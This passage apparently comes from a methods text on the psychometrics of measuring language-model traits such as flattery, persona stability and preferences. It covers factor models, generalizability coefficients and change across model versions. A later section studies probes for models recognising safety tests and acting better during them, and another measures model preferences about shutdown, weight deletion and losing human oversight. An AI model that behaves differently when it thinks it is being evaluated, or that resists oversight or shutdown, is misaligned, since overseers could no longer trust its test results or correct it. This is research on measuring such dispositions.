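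Convergence between two clearly different methods is enough to start with, but no study can separate a trait from every other trait. A matrix with only flattery and caution can't show that the flattery scores are distinct from warmth. Warmth and response length would be harder to separate from flattery than caution, which was probably an easy comparison.

Low correlations can also mean that the subjects are too alike, which lowers validity values just as it lowers generalizability coefficients.

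### Factor models

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations mostly by inspection and thought summary statistics premature. Later researchers turned to *factor models*, which treat each score as a weighted sum of unobserved variables called factors. In the correlated-trait–correlated-method model, a language model's flattery score on the questionnaire is

X = λF + γQ + e

F is its position on a flattery factor, which also influences its flattery scores in the conversations and the task. Q is its position on a questionnaire factor, which also influences its questionnaire score for caution. The weights λ and γ are *loadings*, and e is a residual. Trait factors can correlate with each other, and so can method factors, but trait factors usually can't correlate with method factors. Because every score has its own loadings, the researcher can find that one method is much worse than another.

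Marsh and colleagues describe this model as the conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. Estimation often fails to converge or produces impossible results, such as negative residual variances. These problems occur even with data simulated to fit the model.

The invented matrix is too small for the factor model. Six scores have 21 variances and covariances, and the model has 22 unknowns: twelve loadings, six residual variances, one correlation between the traits and three between the methods. Three traits and three methods would give 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns, which is enough in principle. But a positive correlation between different traits measured by different methods can come from related traits or from related methods. When the loadings are all about the same size, the data barely distinguish between these explanations, and small sampling errors can change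 the estimates a lot.

One repair is to rewrite the equations so that residual variances can't be negative. Fan and Lance tested this in simulations in *A Reformulated Correlated Trait–Correlated Method Model for Multitrait–Multimethod Data* (2016) and found that it often solved the problem. They also found that simplified versions of the original model often gave usable solutions but fitted significantly worse.

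The correlated-uniqueness model drops the method factors and allows the residuals of scores from the same method to correlate. This model has 16 unknowns, and the invented matrix is large enough to estimate them. If the residuals from different methods are unrelated, the correlation between two flattery scores must equal the product of their loadings on the flattery factor. We can therefore calculate the three loadings by hand from the three correlations (0.28, 0.20 and 0.50). They are 0.33 for the questionnaire, 0.84 for the conversations and 0.60 for the task. Squaring them shows that the flattery factor accounts for 11%, 70% and 36% of the variance in these scores, respectively.

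Repeating the calculation for caution lets us estimate how strongly the two traits correlate. The conversations and the task together give an estimate of about 0.2. Comparisons that involve the questionnaire give estimates from 0.7 to slightly above 1, the maximum possible correlation. No single value fits, because the questionnaire scores are affected by something that flattery and caution share. The simpler model assumes that methods are unrelated to each other. If the conversations and the task shared topics, the model would count their shared quirks as flattery.

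Michael Eid proposed choosing one method as a reference and leaving out its method factor. The trait is then whatever the reference method measures reliably, and each other method gets a factor for the part of its scores that the reference can't predict. If the conversations are the reference, correcting the correlation of 0.28 for unreliability gives 0.28/√(0.90 × 0.82) = 0.33. Squaring this, the conversations predict about 11% of the reliable variance in the questionnaire's flattery scores, compared with 44% for the task.

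These numbers are easy to interpret, but they depend on which method is the reference. If the questionnaire were the reference, 89% of the reliable variance in flattery scores from the conversations and 94% of that in scores from the task would count as method-specific, even though these are the two methods that agree with each other. Eid's model is most useful when researchers have a good reason to trust one method before they see the results.

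The sample size these models need depends on the number of factors, the size of the loadings and the reliability of the scores. Studies of people are often large. In *Evaluating the construct validity of objective personality tests*, Koch, Ortner and colleagues (2014) tested 367 students on three occasions to compare self-reports, objective tests and implicit tests of conscientiousness and intelligence. Marsh and colleagues measured 18,047 students on five traits in five school subjects.

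Estimating even one correlation takes a reasonable number of models. With 200 independent models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.28 runs from about 0.15 to 0.40. With 20, it runs from −0.19 to 0.64, and no comparison in the matrix would mean much. As in a G study, extra calls to the same models would not make up for having so few.

Experts disagree about which factor model is best, and Marsh and colleagues recommend returning to the original criteria with better statistics. They measure every combination of trait and method with several items and use those items to estimate correlations free of measurement error. They then test whether, for example, the average validity value exceeds the average correlation between different traits. This is easier to interpret than a full set of method factors, but it still requires a large sample.

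### Methods as a facet

Generalizability theory can describe the same matrix with variance components, treating trait and method as facets crossed with the models. M stands for a model's overall tendency to score high, MT for its interaction with the trait, MK for its interaction with the method, and MTK for its interaction with the particular combination of trait and method. If every score has a variance of 1, correlations equal covariances, and the correlations in each region of the matrix equal a different sum of variance components.

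| Pair of scores | Shared variance | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits, different methods | σ²(M) | 0.16 |
| Same trait, different methods | σ²(M) + σ²(MT) | 0.30 |
| Different traits, same method | σ²(M) + σ²(MK) | 0.32 |
| Same trait, same method, repeated | σ²(M) + σ²(MT) + σ²(MK) + σ²(MTK) | 0.80 |

Subtracting gives 0.16 for M, 0.14 for MT, 0.16 for MK and 0.34 for MTK, which leaves 0.20 for noise between repetitions. Comparing validity values with correlations between different traits measured by different methods tests, on average, whether σ²(MT) is above zero. Comparing them with correlations between different traits measured by the same method tests whether σ²(MT) is larger than σ²(MK).

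Campbell and Fiske discuss real data from a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial items. Philip Vernon had estimated that 61% of the systematic variance was general, about 21% came from the form of the items and about 12% from their content. Subtracting the averages in the test's matrix, as above, gives almost exactly these percentages. Campbell and Fiske considered the general part uninterpretable. It could reflect practical experience that helps with both subjects, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since every item was multiple-choice. The 0.16 for M is ambiguous in the same way.

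Woehr, Putka and Bowler (2012), in *An examination of G-theory methods for modeling multitrait-multimethod data*, derive the links between variance components, the regions of the matrix and the parameters of factor models. They recommend generalizability theory partly because the usual factor models can give ambiguous or wrong results. They also cover multivariate generalizability theory, in which each trait has its own variance components and each pair of traits has covariance components. Applied to the invented matrix, the multivariate version gives a correlation of about 0.54 between the universe scores for flattery and caution, averaged over the three methods, but 0.22 if the questionnaire is left out.

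Michael Kane's *A Sampling Model for Validity* (1982) had already used generalizability theory to define validity. Kane defines a disposition by a universe of observations, and its value as the average over that universe. A measurement is valid to the extent that it estimates this average accurately. Standardising a test restricts the observations to a small part of the universe, which can make scores more consistent while moving them away from the average the researcher wants to estimate. The questionnaire fits this pattern, since it has the highest reliabilities in the matrix and the lowest agreement with other methods.

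On this view, a claim about flattery in general requires generalizing over methods. The trait is fixed, so M and MT belong to the universe score, and everything else is error. A single score from a randomly chosen method has a generalizability coefficient of 0.30, the average validity value. If the claim covers only the method used, the coefficient is 0.80. Averaging flattery scores over three methods raises the coefficient for the general claim to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70/3) = 0.56, and reaching 0.80 would take ten methods.

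Those projections assume the methods are a random sample from a set of interchangeable methods, which is even harder to defend for methods than for prompts. Dropping the questionnaire and averaging the other two methods gives a coefficient of 0.63, higher than with all three. But a researcher who drops every method that disagrees will always find good agreement among the rest, so dropping the questionnaire needs a justification besides the correlations, such as evidence that models agree with contradictory questionnaire items.

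A generalizability study of flattery alone would yield the 0.30, however many methods it included, but the researcher would have to measure a second trait to find that 0.16 of it is common to flattery and caution. The matrix, for its part, doesn't separate the components of a method. The rated conversations have their own prompts, raters and dates, and a researcher can't tell from a low validity value which of these is responsible. A generalizability study that varies them separately can identify the source. The matrix also contains no information about levels. If an update made all 200 models one point more flattering on every method, every correlation would stay the same.

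## What does a claim of change need that a claim about a level does not?

To tell whether an update made a model flatter users more, researchers must subtract an earlier score from a later one, and the difference contains the errors of both. The two scores may also come from different dates, and the platform, the rater or the meaning of the scale may have changed in between.

### The error in a difference

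Psychologists long distrusted difference scores. Suppose many people take a test twice, the scores have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.80 each time, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70. The differences then have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.60. Each test contributes 0.20 of error variance, which leaves 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for real differences in how much people changed. The reliability of the difference is 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. In *How We Should Measure "Change"*, Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby (1970) advised that researchers who ask about gains should usually frame their questions differently.

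David Rogosa, David Brandt and Michele Zimowski later defended the difference score in *A Growth Curve Approach to the Measurement of Change* (1982). They pointed out that the score's reliability is low when people change by similar amounts, but that this doesn't make the estimate of change imprecise. If an update made each of 200 models exactly one point more flattering, the true changes wouldn't vary, so the reliability of the differences would be zero, but the average increase could still be estimated very accurately.

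The defenders' argument is the one that applies to a claim about two versions of one assistant. Such a claim involves only one change, so there is nothing to rank, and the useful quantity is the standard error of that change.

Suppose a researcher gives an old and a new version the same b′ prompts, with r′ calls on each, and subtracts the old average from the new one. V is a version's distance from the overall mean, VP its interaction with a prompt, and e the residual. The prompt effect P is the same in both averages, so it cancels:

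difference = (V₂ − V₁) + average of (VP₂ − VP₁) + average of (e₂ − e₁)

The part in the first brackets is the change the researcher wants to know. The rest is error, and each version contributes its own interactions and residuals. If these are independent, their variances add:

error variance of the change = 2 × [σ²(VP)/b′ + σ²(e)/(b′r′)]

The invented flattery study has variance components of 0.30 for the interaction and 0.50 for the residual. With twenty shared prompts and one call each, the error variance of the change is 2 × (0.015 + 0.025) = 0.08, so the standard error is √0.08, or 0.28 points. With twenty calls on one shared prompt, the error variance is 2 × (0.30 + 0.025) = 0.65 and the standard error is 0.81 points.

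If the two versions receive different prompts, the prompt effect no longer cancels and its component, 0.20, returns to the sum.

| Calls to each version | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, 1 call each | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1 prompt, 20 calls | 0.81 | 1.02 |

Even the best of these designs is fairly weak. The ten models in the invented study had universe scores with a standard deviation of 0.45, and an update that moved an assistant by that much would produce a change of only 1.6 standard errors.

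These figures are probably too pessimistic for real updates, because the 0.30 came from ten unrelated models. Two versions of one assistant are likely to share many quirks, such as gushing about poems, and shared quirks cancel just as the prompt effect does. If the versions' interactions correlated 0.80, only a fifth of the interaction component would remain. The standard errors with shared prompts would then fall to 0.24 for twenty prompts and 0.41 for one.

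The researcher doesn't have to guess this correlation. With twenty shared prompts, she can calculate the change on each prompt, take the standard deviation of the twenty changes and divide it by the square root of 20. This gives the standard error of the average change, which already reflects the correlation. With one prompt she has only one change, so she can't estimate from the scores how much it would vary on other prompts.

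In one respect, a change is easier to establish than a level. A scoring rule that overrates every response by one point makes every level wrong by one point, but it doesn't affect the difference between two versions of a system. The error cancels only if it is the same for both versions.

### Old and new versions on the same days

If a study tests the old version before an update and the new version after it, both the version and the date differ, so anything else that happened between the two dates can look like an effect of the update. Lin lists the reverse problem, *version-drift confounding*, among the threats to psychological experiments on language models. A researcher applies a treatment between two rounds of data collection, the provider silently updates the model in the meantime, and the update looks like an effect of the treatment.

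Suppose the old version averages 3.0 for flattery in March and the new version averages 3.6 in May. The researcher then runs the old version again in May, and it averages 3.4. Apart from sampling error, 0.4 of the apparent 0.6 increase is due to something else that changed between March and May, and only 0.2 is due to the new version. The provider may have changed a setting that affects both versions, or the model that scores the responses may now give higher flattery scores to similar responses.

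Running both versions on the same days removes the effect of the date for the same reason that shared prompts remove the effect of the prompt. The interaction between version and day remains, and only testing on more days can reduce it. The researcher should also alternate calls to the two versions within each day, since a provider can change a configuration partway through. If the developer released new weights and a new system prompt together, same-day runs of the two packages can't separate their effects. If only the platform changed, a comparison through the API may find no difference.

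Concurrent testing is possible only while both versions are available. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from April 2025. Meta had released one publicly. The other had appeared on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses, and was no longer accessible, but the site's operators had published a set of its responses. The researchers gave the public version the same prompts and had a language model judge each pair of responses side by side.

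The *strength* measure, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of all prompts on which one model shows a trait more than the other, minus the share on which it shows the trait less. The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity and 0.92 for complimenting the user. Because the annotator judged both responses together, its standards couldn't drift between versions. The two versions may still have been served differently, but that difference would have to explain a gap on nearly every prompt.

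The same approach would help the reader in the original flattery example. She could mix the conversations from before and after the update, hide the dates, and reread them all. If she has become quicker to see flattery, she will now see more of it in both groups.

### Three families of models over successive releases

Findeis and colleagues also compared releases from three model families over about a year. They gave each model the same 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared its responses on 40 traits with those of one dated GPT-4o snapshot. For each trait, they took the largest difference between any two releases in a family. Averaged over the traits, this difference was 0.26 for ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini.

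Noise inflates these averages, because the largest of several measured differences is above zero even when nothing has changed. For a trait whose 95% intervals are about ±0.05, noise alone would produce a largest difference of roughly 0.04 among three releases. That is too small to explain the results, though it makes up a larger share of 0.13 than of 0.26. Some of the change in the Claude family may also be a difference between product lines, because the first three releases are Sonnet models and the last is from the larger Opus line.

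Complimenting the user, the trait closest to flattery, fell sharply in the Gemini family, from a strength of 0.55 (interval 0.50 to 0.59) for Gemini 2.5 Pro to −0.03 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.03 for 3.1 Pro. ChatGPT models went from 0.20 for GPT-5-Chat to −0.10 for GPT-5.1-Chat and about zero for GPT-5.3-Chat. Claude models stayed between −0.07 and −0.01. For this period and these prompts, the data don't support the idea that assistants compliment their users more with each release.

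The researchers repeated the scoring with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the annotator in place of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Compliments still fell between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, by 0.44 instead of 0.58. But the two annotators gave opposite results on whether GPT-5.1-Chat made more confident statements than GPT-5-Chat. With the Gemini annotator, strength fell from 0.13 to −0.12, and with the Claude annotator it rose from −0.18 to 0.44. GPT-5.1-Chat's responses were much shorter, and one annotator may have scored brevity as confidence. Either way, at least one annotator's error differed between the two releases, so it didn't cancel when they were compared.

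### Traits, states and occasions

Some influences shift all the responses collected on one occasion and are gone by the next. Rolf Steyer and Manfred Schmitt developed *latent state-trait theory* to separate these influences from traits. A trait is a property that endures over the period studied, while a state also depends on mood or circumstances at the time.

Nussbaum, Potgieter and Chmielewski (2017), in *A Latent Trait Model for Multivariate Longitudinal Data*, write a person's underlying response to one questionnaire item on one occasion as

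X = σZ + τS + γε

Z is the trait, which is the same on every occasion. S is the effect of the occasion, which all items share on that occasion, and ε is error specific to one item on one occasion. All three have a variance of 1, and σ² + τ² + γ² = 1, so σ², τ² and γ² are shares of the item's variance.

Two items answered on the same day share both the trait and the occasion, so their correlation is σ₁σ₂ + τ₁τ₂. If the person answers them two weeks apart, the items share only the trait, and their correlation is σ₁σ₂. The difference, τ₁τ₂, is the occasion effect. Data from a single day give only the sum, so a questionnaire can look highly consistent because each person's mood stayed the same for the twenty minutes it took to answer.

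Nussbaum and colleagues applied the model to 440 students who took the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, on two occasions two weeks apart. For an item about being original and having new ideas, they attributed 41% of the variance to the trait, 15% to the occasion and 43% to item error. A second estimation method gave 33%, 24% and 43%. The two methods gave the same share for error but divided the rest differently between trait and occasion, which are hard to separate with only two occasions.

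It isn't obvious what would count as a state in a language model. The weights don't change between calls, and a call that starts a new conversation carries nothing over from the last one, unless the platform has a memory feature. An occasion effect must therefore come from something the calls share, such as the provider's settings that day or the earlier part of a conversation. The oddly frequent zeros that Vasilyev found from Claude Opus 5 on five September days would count as an effect of the provider's settings.

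Conversations matter more in practice, because many studies ask all their questions in a single conversation. Lin warns that a model's earlier responses become part of the text it continues, which pushes later responses towards coherence with them. If a superficial feature of the prompt determined the first response, agreement among the later ones is not evidence of a stable trait. Asking each question in a new conversation removes this source of agreement.

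If a system is tested on one occasion before an update and one after, the difference between the scores includes the change in the trait, the difference between the two states, and item error. Adding items reduces only the item error. The students' model also uses a single Z for both occasions, so it assumes that the trait didn't change. To test whether an update changed a disposition, the researcher needs a separate Z for each version and several occasions with each version.

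### A scale whose meaning changes

The students chose whole numbers from 1 to 5, while X is continuous. Nussbaum and colleagues connect the two with *cut points*, the levels of X at which a student moves from one number to the next, and they assume that an item's cut points are the same on both occasions. If the cut points move, a student's answers can change even though the trait hasn't.

A shift in the reader's threshold could fully explain the original flattery example. Suppose the amount of flattery in an assistant's conversations follows a normal distribution, and the reader marks a conversation as flattering when it exceeds her threshold. If the threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean, she marks 40% of conversations. If complaints from other users lower it to 0.52 standard deviations below the mean, she marks 70%, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

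Psychometricians call the required stability *measurement invariance*. A rater can break it, but so can the system being measured. For example, a developer might train a new version of a system not to claim personal habits. On a questionnaire, the new version would then disagree with the item "I praise people's work", even if it praised drafts as much as before. Its lower score would reflect a change in how it describes itself.

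Rescoring old responses with the current rater shows whether the rater's threshold has moved, because the responses themselves can't have changed. It doesn't help with the questionnaire item, where the same number means something different for each version, so the researcher also needs a measure that doesn't depend on self-description, such as scored conversations. Mixing old and new responses and hiding which version produced each one protects against a drifting rater, but not against one who systematically misreads the new version's style.

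### Change within a conversation

A model's behaviour can change during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, because each response depends on everything said so far. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues measured this kind of change with assigned characters in *Stable Personas* (2026). They instructed seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, or gave them no character. Each model completed a self-report questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. Three of the seven also rated, as observers, what every model had written, including their own texts, on a matching scale without seeing the instructions.

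Across 3,473 separate conversations, the assigned character accounted for 92.3% of the variance in self-reports and 89.5% in observers' ratings, while repetition under identical conditions accounted for about 7% of each. The researchers had deliberately chosen characters at opposite ends of the scale, which makes almost any other source of variation look small. The result is good evidence that models consistently follow instructions to play such characters, but it is not evidence about the models' own dispositions.

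In another 1,370 conversations, each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner. Between turns 6 and 18, the observers' ratings fell by 3.5 points for the high-symptom characters and 2.4 for the moderate ones, while self-reports moved by 0.2 points or less. In the variance analysis, turn accounted for only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings, which the researchers took as confirmation of high stability. But that analysis included no interaction between turn and character. The ratings of the other two groups rose slightly, so a single turn effect for all characters understates the decline for the high-symptom ones. Agreement among the observers also declined during the conversations, with reliability falling from 0.83 to 0.69.

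The same group (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) investigated the decline further in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, using five models and 3,952 shorter conversations. The models played students, either in open conversation or answering a script of fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. Over nine turns, observer ratings of high-symptom students fell by 4.0 points in open conversation and by 0.1 with the script. Self-reports again hardly changed.

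The models may have gradually dropped the character. The researchers also suggest that an open conversation may drift away from subjects where inattention or impulsiveness would be visible. The observers rated only the latest three turns each time, so if those turns were about lunch, a low rating may mean that the student had no occasion to seem distracted. The score would then mean something different at the end of the conversation than at the beginning. The script keeps the opportunities equal, but it also keeps prompting the behaviour, so its steady ratings don't prove that the character would have persisted without those prompts.

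At each checkpoint, the researchers copied the conversation, gave the questionnaire to the copy, and continued the original without it, so the questionnaire had no effect on what came next. Researchers can't do this with people, and a person who fills in a questionnaire about attention may think about attention for the rest of the day.

### Life events and retest noise

*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated people change after events such as marriage, unemployment or retirement. Models played 100 invented characters. Each character completed the Big Five Inventory, read about one of 11 events, wrote a reflection on it, and completed the inventory again.

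The researchers measured the average size of the change in each trait, ignoring its direction. This average is above zero even without an event, because random increases and decreases don't cancel. For a baseline, eight models took the inventory twice with no event in between. On the five-point scale, scores moved by 0.025 to 0.080 points without an event and by 0.100 to 0.237 with an event and a reflection. The ratio of movement with an event to movement without one ranged from 1.6 for GPT-5.5 to about 9 for Qwen2.5-14B. If a study reported only the 0.10 movement for GPT-5.5, readers would not know that its scores move by 0.064 without an event.

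The original and reworded events moved scores in the same direction in 80% to 93% of the 55 combinations of event and trait, depending on the model. After three turns of unrelated conversation, 63% to 85% of the clear changes still had the same direction.

Chance doesn't explain the changes, but they may not be specific to the events. In the main study of 11 models, traits changed about as often when research on humans gives no reason to expect a change as when it does. A retest after an equally long story about nothing important would be a stricter baseline than a retest after no story, because it would show how much any new text changes the scores.

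None of these changes involved the weights. If a researcher opens a new conversation and leaves out the divorce, the character starts from the original description again, but an update to the weights can affect the first response of every new conversation. To attribute a difference to the version, researchers need to compare the old and new versions at the same point in conversations with the same history. The simulated students lost 4 of 36 points in nine turns with no update, so comparing one version's first responses with another's ninth could show a change of that size even if the two models were identical.

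## How much of a measured disposition belongs to the model?

Reordering the questions in a personality questionnaire can change how a language model scores on it. In *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave open models two questionnaires in 250 random orders. They ran the models at temperature 0, which makes responses most repeatable, so that the variation would come from the order. Responses to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale even for models with more than 400 billion parameters, and smaller models varied more. Rewriting items about human experience to suit a language model did not significantly change the variability.

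The order mattered because each model answered all the questions in one conversation and could see its earlier answers. The researchers also reworded the questions and tested the models with and without this history. Without the history, models with fewer than 50 billion parameters were much more consistent, but the four larger ones were less consistent than with it. Starting a new conversation for each question therefore doesn't make every model's answers stable.

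The 0.3 figure is for single questions. A trait score on the Big Five Inventory averages the answers to eight to ten questions, so it would vary by only about 0.1 if the shifts were independent. It would vary more if a particular order pushed related answers in the same direction. Whether either amount is large depends on how much the models differ, which researchers can measure by testing every model with every prompt.

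### Five ways to ask about the same outcome

Studies of language models' preferences have produced conflicting results. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that models have coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences are more coherent. The same year, Mikaelson and colleagues found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of the combinations of model and category they tested, and none at all in 54.2%. The studies used different models, outcomes and prompts, any of which could explain the disagreement.

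In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Jason Hung kept the models and outcomes fixed and varied the *instrument*, the prompt format that elicits a preference. The 15 outcomes all concern AI welfare, and include shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of human oversight. Eight models faced every outcome through five instruments, five times each:

- **Forced choice.** The model chooses between two described states.
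- **Self-prediction.** The model predicts which state it would choose.
- **Numerical ramp.** The model collects points from an option that also carries a cost. Its score is the level of cost at which it stops.
- **Verbal ramp.** This works the same way, with the levels of cost described in words.
- **Exchange rate.** The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

The object of measurement is a model's profile, its pattern of scores across the 15 outcomes. Because the instruments use different units, Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument. This gives every model the same average on every instrument, so the components for model, instrument and their interaction are zero by construction. The study can't show, for example, whether one model objects to everything more strongly than another. The remaining components all involve the outcomes:

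| Source | Component | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | The ranking that all models and instruments share |
| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | Changes in that ranking from one instrument to another |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | A model's own departures from the shared ranking, on every instrument |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | Departures that appear for one model on one instrument |
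| Residual | 0.3279 | Differences between repetitions |

The third and fourth rows are the model-specific signal, and the instrument-dependent part of it is 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279), or 87.6%.

With five instruments and five repetitions on each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.0279/0.0803 = 0.348

With one instrument and one repetition, the coefficient is 0.051. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten raises the coefficient only from 0.348 to 0.378, while doubling the instruments instead raises it to 0.516. A coefficient of 0.70 would take about 22 instruments, 0.80 about 38, and 0.90 about 85.

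These coefficients describe how a model differs from the other models. A claim that a model prefers one outcome to another also depends on the ranking it shares with them. For that claim, the outcome component is added to the signal and the instrument-by-outcome component is added to the error. Using the same table, the coefficient is then 0.2162/(0.2162 + 0.5087/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.65, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments. This result is much less discouraging, though most studies use only one instrument. The five models in the analysis agreed fairly closely, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between their average profiles, so there was little model-specific signal for any instrument to detect.

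### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

A model that recognises a safety test might behave better during it, so researchers look for signs of recognition in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. They average the activations separately over prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a *probe* scores new text by where its activations fall along that direction. The model's overall score measures how well the probe separates test questions from ordinary requests, from 0 for chance to 0.5 for perfect separation.

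Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined how much this score depends on the wording of the prompts. He wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary deployment, and crossed them to make 36 framings, each surrounding the same task text. The main analysis covers four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The next table shows three framings. All three describe an evaluation as a trial that human supervisors watch, and they differ only in how they describe deployment. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

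| Deployment description | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who happened to choose the first description would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, and one who chose the third would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 framings, 21 correlations are positive and 15 are negative. The smallest model scores highest under 11 framings, and the largest model scores highest under 14.

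The model accounts for 0.8% of the total variance in scores, which includes the main effects of framings and items. The generalizability coefficient leaves those effects out and is still only 0.018 for one framing and one block of items. The index of dependability, which includes them, is 0.014.

For k framings and n blocks of scoring items, the D-study formula from the flattery example gains a term for the items:

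Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MF)/k + σ²(MI)/n + σ²(e)/(kn)]

MF is the interaction between model and framing, and MI is the interaction between model and item block. MF is 13.4 times as large as MI, so unlimited items with one framing would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while unlimited framings with the original items would raise it to 0.541.

Noël estimates that a coefficient of 0.80 requires about nine framings if the four models differ as much as their published scores imply. Those scores span 0.102, but the models' averages over the 36 framings span only 0.023. With the measured differences, no number of framings would reach 0.80 using the original items, and even with unlimited items it would take nearly 190 framings. Nine is probably too low for these models, because each published score comes from a single framing, and interactions between the models and that framing inflate the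 spread.

The 36 framings also aren't 36 independent draws, since each description appears in six of them. Accounting for this overlap lowers the coefficient for the full design from 0.629 to 0.257. Researchers who build prompts by combining a few interchangeable parts can easily overlook the same problem.

### Artefacts and sampling error

Part of Hung's 87.6% could come from the way he standardised the scores. Some instruments are noisier than others, and standardisation makes the same preference look weaker on a noisy instrument than on a precise one. This difference would count as an interaction even if all five instruments measured the same preferences.

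To estimate the size of this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies with the same dimensions, in which each model had one profile that determined its scores on every instrument. The instrument-dependent share averaged 27.8% in these simulations, with a 95th percentile of 36.5% and a maximum of 44.2%. This *null floor* is well above zero even though the simulations included no real instrument effect, but the artefact is much too small to explain 87.6%.

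Noël ran a related check on probe scores published by Archit Manek, with a less reassuring result. He rebuilt the probe after randomly flipping the labels that gave its direction a meaning, and the resulting directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. The test questions and ordinary requests also differ so much in vocabulary that a simple word-count classifier separates them almost perfectly. More framings would make the scores more repeatable but wouldn't show that they measure awareness of being tested.

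Hung's variance analysis needs a score in every cell, so it excludes three of the eight models. Hermes 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.1 had gaps, partly because Claude often refused. The 87.6% therefore covers only GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of Gemini's exchange-rate answers, 96% were zero, and standardisation gave the few others the same spread as a full profile. However, the share stays above 81% when any one instrument is left out and above 78% when any one model is left out. It falls to 77.7% without the four outcomes whose verbal ramp varied something other than intensity, such as delay or probability.

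The coefficient is much less certain than the comparison with the null floor. The published components imply that the mean square for model by outcome is 1.53 times the mean square for the three-way interaction, with 56 and 224 degrees of freedom. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95% interval around 0.348 runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.58. The number of instruments needed for a coefficient of 0.80, estimated at about 38, could then be as low as 15 or as high as 500. The data still strongly support the claim that one instrument is too few.

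### Human oversight and the four zeros

Hung also analysed each outcome separately, to see how consistently the models differ in their attitude to it. Human oversight had by far the highest coefficient:

0.154 / (0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894

Criticism and the properties of a successor model followed at 0.769 and 0.746, and no other outcome exceeded 0.63.

Hung describes human oversight as the only claim in the study that a different instrument would reproduce. But its coefficient of 0.894 is for an average over five instruments, and the coefficient for one instrument with five repetitions is 0.63. With five models, the 95% interval around 0.894 runs from about 0.60 to 0.99, and the estimate is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of 15. One instrument with five repetitions is still much more reliable for human oversight than for the whole profile, where its coefficient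 is 0.10. The models seem to differ in how they rate losing oversight relative to the other outcomes, in a way that several prompt formats can detect.

The estimated model component was negative for four outcomes, and Hung set it to zero for each: weight deletion, compute reduction, loss of memory between conversations, and the ability to leave a distressing interaction. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and lets some Claude models end distressing conversations, so preferences about these outcomes could affect real policies.

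Weight deletion has the largest interaction between model and instrument of any outcome, at 0.683. The models differed a lot on each instrument, but which models appeared more averse to deletion depended on the instrument.

The zeros are weak evidence that these outcomes are harder to measure than the others. With five models and five instruments, an outcome with a true coefficient of 0.50 would produce an estimate of zero about one time in four. If all 15 outcomes had a true coefficient of 0.50, we'd expect about four zeros. Hung says that the five instruments can't separate the models on these outcomes, but that this doesn't show the models are indifferent to them.

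### Whether the prompts were too varied

A researcher can make the prompt component as large as she likes by writing stranger prompts. Noël considers this the most serious objection to his result. He replies that two groups had independently published correlations between probe scores and model size, one positive and one negative, and that both fall within the range of correlations he found across his 36 framings. He therefore thinks his framings cover the range of current practice without going beyond it.

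This reply is weaker than it looks, because his correlations run from −0.988 to +0.939. That is 96% of the possible range, so almost any published result would fall inside it. The framings themselves are better evidence. A private chat, an application and an agent's task are all ordinary descriptions of deployment that a researcher could easily have chosen. Noël concedes that the size of the framing component depends on his design. A fairer estimate would use framings that several research groups wrote without knowing about the comparison.

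The reversal could also be noise, since a correlation across four models is very unstable. If the slopes were random and symmetric around zero, there would be a 0.83 probability that every evaluation description had both positive and negative partners. Noël therefore split the scoring items in half and calculated each framing's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after correction for the shorter test, so the slope depends mostly on the framing rather than the particular items.

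It is harder to argue that the variety among Hung's instruments is artificial, because three of the five take at least part of their wording from published studies. Some may even be too similar. Averaged over models, the results from forced choice and self-prediction correlate at 0.99, so these are almost one instrument, and the two ramps correlate at 0.86. But forced choice correlates at 0.01 with the numerical ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. The near-duplicates make the instruments appear to agree more than they would if each came from a different family.

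Hung had to write the favourable half of the verbal ramp himself, and an error there could have reversed its scores and produced the negative correlation. His checks before data collection found no such error, though he doesn't consider them conclusive. Such an error wouldn't explain the low agreement between forced choice and the numerical ramp.

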